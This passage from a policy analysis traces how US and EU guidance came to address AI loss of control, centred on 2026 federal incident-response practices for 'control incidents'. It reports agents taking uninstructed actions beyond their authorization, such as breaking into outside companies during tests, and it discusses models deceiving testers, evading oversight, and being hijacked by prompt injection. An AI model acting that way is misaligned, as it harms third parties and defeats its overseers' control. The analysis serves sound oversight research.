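**The immaturity of tests.** Both documents acknowledge that the science of measuring AI risks is undeveloped. AISI calls its own approaches "nascent" and says best practices for evaluating models are still changing. But those approaches were tests for misuse, and AISI recommended them anyway.

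Tests for loss of control may well have been even less mature. Testing for misuse mainly requires finding out what a model can do, but testing for loss of control also requires finding out what it tends to do when nobody directs it, and a model capable of deception might behave differently during a test. This is a sensible reason to postpone the subject, but neither document gives it, so the explanation is an inference.

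Weapons and cyberattacks appeared as threats in the order, in developers' policies and later in the Trump administration's instructions to the institute. AISI could find experts, existing practices and political support for covering them. This agreement would explain why NIST applied its evidence threshold unevenly, and it is probably the best explanation for the misuse guidance. This is an inference, since no known document says that AISI chose its subject this way.

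The institute's remit is the weakest explanation for why the 2024 and 2025 drafts left out loss of control. Neither the order nor the presidential memorandum of October 2024 limited AISI to misuse, although the order included a specific request for help with red-teaming.

The institute's remit evidently allowed it to address loss of control. In June 2025 the Commerce Department told it to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", which might have discouraged a change. But in October 2026 the institute, by then renamed CAISSI, helped write the new guidance under almost the same list of tasks.

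### What commenters asked for

The known comments on this point accepted the misuse guidance's narrow scope and asked for a second document. The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025) says the draft "appropriately focuses on misuse risk" but misuse is only one part of the safety concerns about foundation models. It encourages NIST to write a complementary document on technical risks such as misalignment and loss of control. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute made a similar request about the first draft.

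This division of the work is reasonable because a threat profile starts with an attacker, and there is no attacker when an agent exceeds its task on its own.

Two of the center's other requests would have helped with loss of control even without a second document. It wanted companies to report security incidents as well as confirmed misuse, which might have covered an agent that broke into another company's systems during a test. It also wanted developers to promise not to retaliate against employees who raise safety concerns in good faith, because employees may be the first to notice that an agent has left its test environment.

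In another early, more general request, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS, 2024) asked NIST that February to recommend that developers of dual-use foundation models maintain incident response plans. AISI's guidance included advice on responding to misuse, but federal advice for developers on responding to their own agents did not come until October 2026.

### The European Union's approach

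The European Union, by contrast, included loss of control in its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. The code's Safety and Security chapter lists it as one of four systemic risks, the same four that xAI later adopted. The chapter describes loss of control as humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Two months later, California included a model evading its developer's control in its definition of catastrophic risk.

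A company that signs the EU chapter has to assess all four risks for every model the chapter covers, even if nobody has seen the model cause such harm. The EU thus requires developers to gather the kind of evidence that NIST waited for before including a risk in the Profile. Signing is voluntary, although the AI Act behind the code is binding.

The code included loss of control and came out only six months after AISI's second draft, so immature tests did not make it impossible to include the subject. They do limit what including it achieves, because a developer can write an assessment of loss of control and still lack a test that would reliably detect it.

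### From workshop to guidance in 2026

In the summer of 2026, several developers disclosed that their agents had acted beyond what they were authorized to do. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by an executive at a security company, counts roughly 30 such disclosures from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta between July and October. About half of the incidents reached an outside party, such as the model-hosting company Hugging Face or Australia's Medicare portal.

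These incidents largely meet the evidence threshold NIST set in the Profile, where it said future revisions would add risks as empirical evidence indicated them. NIST could now add loss of control without changing that rule.

NIST instead addressed the subject through incident response, which is how organisations prepare for and handle failures. In *AI Incident Management*, Raunak and Cihon (2026) trace this work to the AI Action Plan of July 2025, which directed the government to prepare for AI failures that affect critical services. Their slides are from a NIST workshop on May 14, 2026, before the summer's disclosures, so the disclosures didn't start the work, though they may have sped it up or changed its focus.

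NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published the result, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, on October 16, 2026. It recommends ten voluntary practices. Members of a consortium task group on monitoring and containing agents gave feedback, according to ExecutiveGov.

Earlier guidance on adopting AI agents, from CISA, the NSA and agencies in four other countries, already listed "behavioral misalignment" among its concerns, according to TechTarget's *News brief*. The October document is therefore not the first government effort to advise designers and deployers on the risks of agents, although an analysis in the National Law Review calls it that. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) makes the narrower, more defensible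 claim that the document is the most detailed federal cybersecurity guidance on securing the environments in which developers test models.

### What counts as a control incident

The October document defines an "SI control incident", using the federal government's new term for AI, as one or more agents taking significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. The limits broken must be meant to define the agent's task or ensure human oversight. They can be implicit, so breaking an unwritten rule can count as a control incident.

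"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an adversary directed the agent to take the action. The National Law Review explains that prompt injection counts as an instruction. So does a backdoor that someone deliberately built into the model.

Suppose Larkfield tests whether Heron can find security flaws in a simulated company, and Heron emails a real supplier to ask for a password. How Larkfield should classify this depends on the cause:

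- If nobody told Heron to contact outsiders, it is a control incident.
- If Heron read a web page on which an attacker had hidden the request, an adversary instructed it, and Larkfield has an ordinary security incident.
- If an engineer told Heron to email the supplier, it followed its operator's instructions. Larkfield may have broken the law, but it didn't lose control of the agent.
- If Larkfield's software blocked the email just before it went out, the event is probably a "near-miss", the agencies' term for an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident.

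Larkfield may not know the cause until it has investigated, so it should probably stop Heron and preserve the evidence in every case.

Some real cases are harder to classify. TechRadar reports that a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner left Anthropic's test machines connected to the live internet, although the models' instructions described an offline simulation. If an agent attacks a real company because its instructions say the company is simulated, it has left the scope its operator intended, but it has arguably done what the operator told it. The human mistake doesn't rule out a control incident, because the agencies' examples of such incidents include an agent exploiting a weakness that human error introduced.

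The definition also separates control incidents, which an AI system causes, from conventional cybersecurity incidents, which target a computer system. An agent that breaks into another company's systems causes both, while one that makes an unauthorized payment or moves physical equipment without permission may cause only a control incident.

### The audience and the five stages

NIST, NSA and CISA wrote the practices mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with limited human supervision. They may also apply to companies that deploy such agents. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, CISA described the audience more narrowly, emphasising unreleased agents with "reduced safeguards" and other high-risk systems that aren't public.

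This emphasis makes sense because testers often remove safeguards to find out what a model can do, as AISI and its successors have recommended. Removing them makes a misuse test more accurate, but it can also make an agent more dangerous while the test is running.

The ten practices fall into five stages:

- **Prepare** has two practices, on technical controls and on getting staff and the organisation ready. They include assessing the risks before training or testing begins, and starting only if senior leaders are satisfied with the level of risk.
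- **Detect** has two, on watching for unexpected activity and on making sure that the monitoring works.
- **Respond** has two, on preserving evidence and on stopping the activity.
- **Recover** has one, on confirming that the agent is contained before it resumes work. The organisation also records why it decided to restart and what risk it accepted.
- **Report** has three, on informing affected parties, the government and the public.

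The decision to start or restart depends on whether leaders are "satisfied", so each company still sets its own limit, as it does under the AI RMF. But a company that follows the recovery practice will have a written record of its reasons, which is the kind of evidence needed to show that guidance changed a decision.

Under one recommendation on recovery, the response to an incident during training shouldn't reinforce the behaviour or make it harder to detect later. The deception experiment, which NIST removed from the Profile, raised a similar worry that further training might make a problem less visible without fixing it.

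### Where the practices come from

In the introduction, the agencies name two NIST computer security documents as a basis for the practices, the Cybersecurity Framework and the incident response guide, SP 800-61. They do not mention the Profile or the misuse guidance there. ExecutiveGov's list of the sources adds a report on identity tokens and the institute's own experience of testing frontier models, but it does not include the Profile or the misuse guidance either.

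The October practices therefore seem to draw more on computer security than on the AI RMF. They share some advice with the misuse guidance, such as planning who will handle incidents and running drills, but this advice is standard in computer security, so the overlap is not evidence that they borrowed from the misuse guidance. Drawing on computer security may help the practices spread, since developers already cite NIST's security standards more precisely than its AI guidance.

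### What remains uncovered

The October practices partly close the gap. They give developers federal advice on handling agents that exceed their instructions, but they don't do for loss of control everything that the misuse guidance does for misuse:

| Situation | Misuse guidance, January 2025 draft | October 2026 practices |
|---|---|---|
| A criminal uses a model to plan a cyberattack | Covered | Not a control incident |
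| An attacker's hidden instructions make an agent steal data | Arguably covered as deliberate misuse | Not a control incident |
| An agent breaks into an outside company during a test, uninstructed | Outside the scope | Covered |
| A customer's agent does the same after release | Outside the scope | "May also apply" |
| A developer wants to forecast, before training, whether a model will evade oversight | Outside the scope | No practice devoted to it |

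The last row probably shows the most important gap. The October practices call for a risk assessment before a training run, but none of the ten is mainly about measuring a model's tendency to deceive or escape. A company could therefore be well prepared to contain Heron without knowing how likely Heron is to do either.

The organisations that agents harmed are also outside the main audience. TechRadar's article points out that none of the outside victims was training or testing an agent at the time. The practices call for developers to notify these organisations but don't help the organisations protect themselves. The article also criticises the practices for counting behaviour caused by prompt injection as instructed. That criticism is weaker, because a document about control needs to distinguish an agent hijacked by an attacker from one that exceeded its task on its own. As a result, companies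 need other guidance for hijacked agents.

Speed is another weakness. According to the article, OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after the breach there, and Google took about four months to confirm that Gemini had breached three companies in May. The October document asks organisations to inform the public "as early as feasible", where appropriate. It also asks them to meet their legal reporting duties and then voluntarily share details of control incidents with CAISSI and the NSA. A state could hardly accept these requests in place of its own reporting deadline. A Senate bill would set a firmer rule, giving large AI suppliers to the Pentagon 72 hours to report security incidents, according to The Vanguard USA.

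The practices may still acquire some legal weight. Lawyers writing in the National Law Review expect them to become a benchmark for judging whether a company designed and deployed its AI reasonably, and expect the new definitions to appear in contracts, insurance questionnaires and lawsuits. The document itself, however, says it isn't legal or compliance guidance.

ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants in the May workshop found traditional incident response methods inadequate for AI. For example, isolating one computer may not stop an agent that can act through many connected services, and investigators may be unable to reproduce an incident because the same system can behave differently the next time. According to MeriTalk, NIST is considering a second part of its incident response guide that would cover malfunctions and unintended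 actions as well as misuse. If NIST writes it, federal guidance would treat misuse and loss of control together for the first time, though only in responding to incidents that have already happened.
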